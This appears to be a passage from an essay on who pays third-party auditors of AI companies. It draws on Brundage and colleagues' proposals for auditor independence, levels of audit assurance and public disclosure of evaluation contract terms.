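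### Too little evidence to compare payment models

Brundage and colleagues recommend several protections that would be useful no matter who pays the auditor. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and companies to use standard contract terms, so that a company cannot shop for a favourable auditor. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB would check the auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation.

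The paper calls for urgent exploration of payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Its many authors include Ball and people from METR, Apollo Research, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company. These organisations would gain or lose income depending on which model is adopted, and being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim. Their agreement that the question needs more work is still informative, because many of them already audit AI companies or design the rules for audits.

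They also grade audits by how much confidence the results justify, from level 1, the best current practice, to level 4, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally possible. Changing who pays can give an evaluator a better reason to look and to report what it finds, but for now even a diligent and honest evaluator could miss something a company had carefully hidden.

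Secrecy makes it difficult to find out which payment model works best. Researchers could compare factory audits because they knew whether the factory or its customer had paid for each one. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the contract terms for AI evaluations. If every AI evaluation report disclosed who chose the evaluator, who paid and how much, and who could prevent publication, researchers could begin to make the same comparison.
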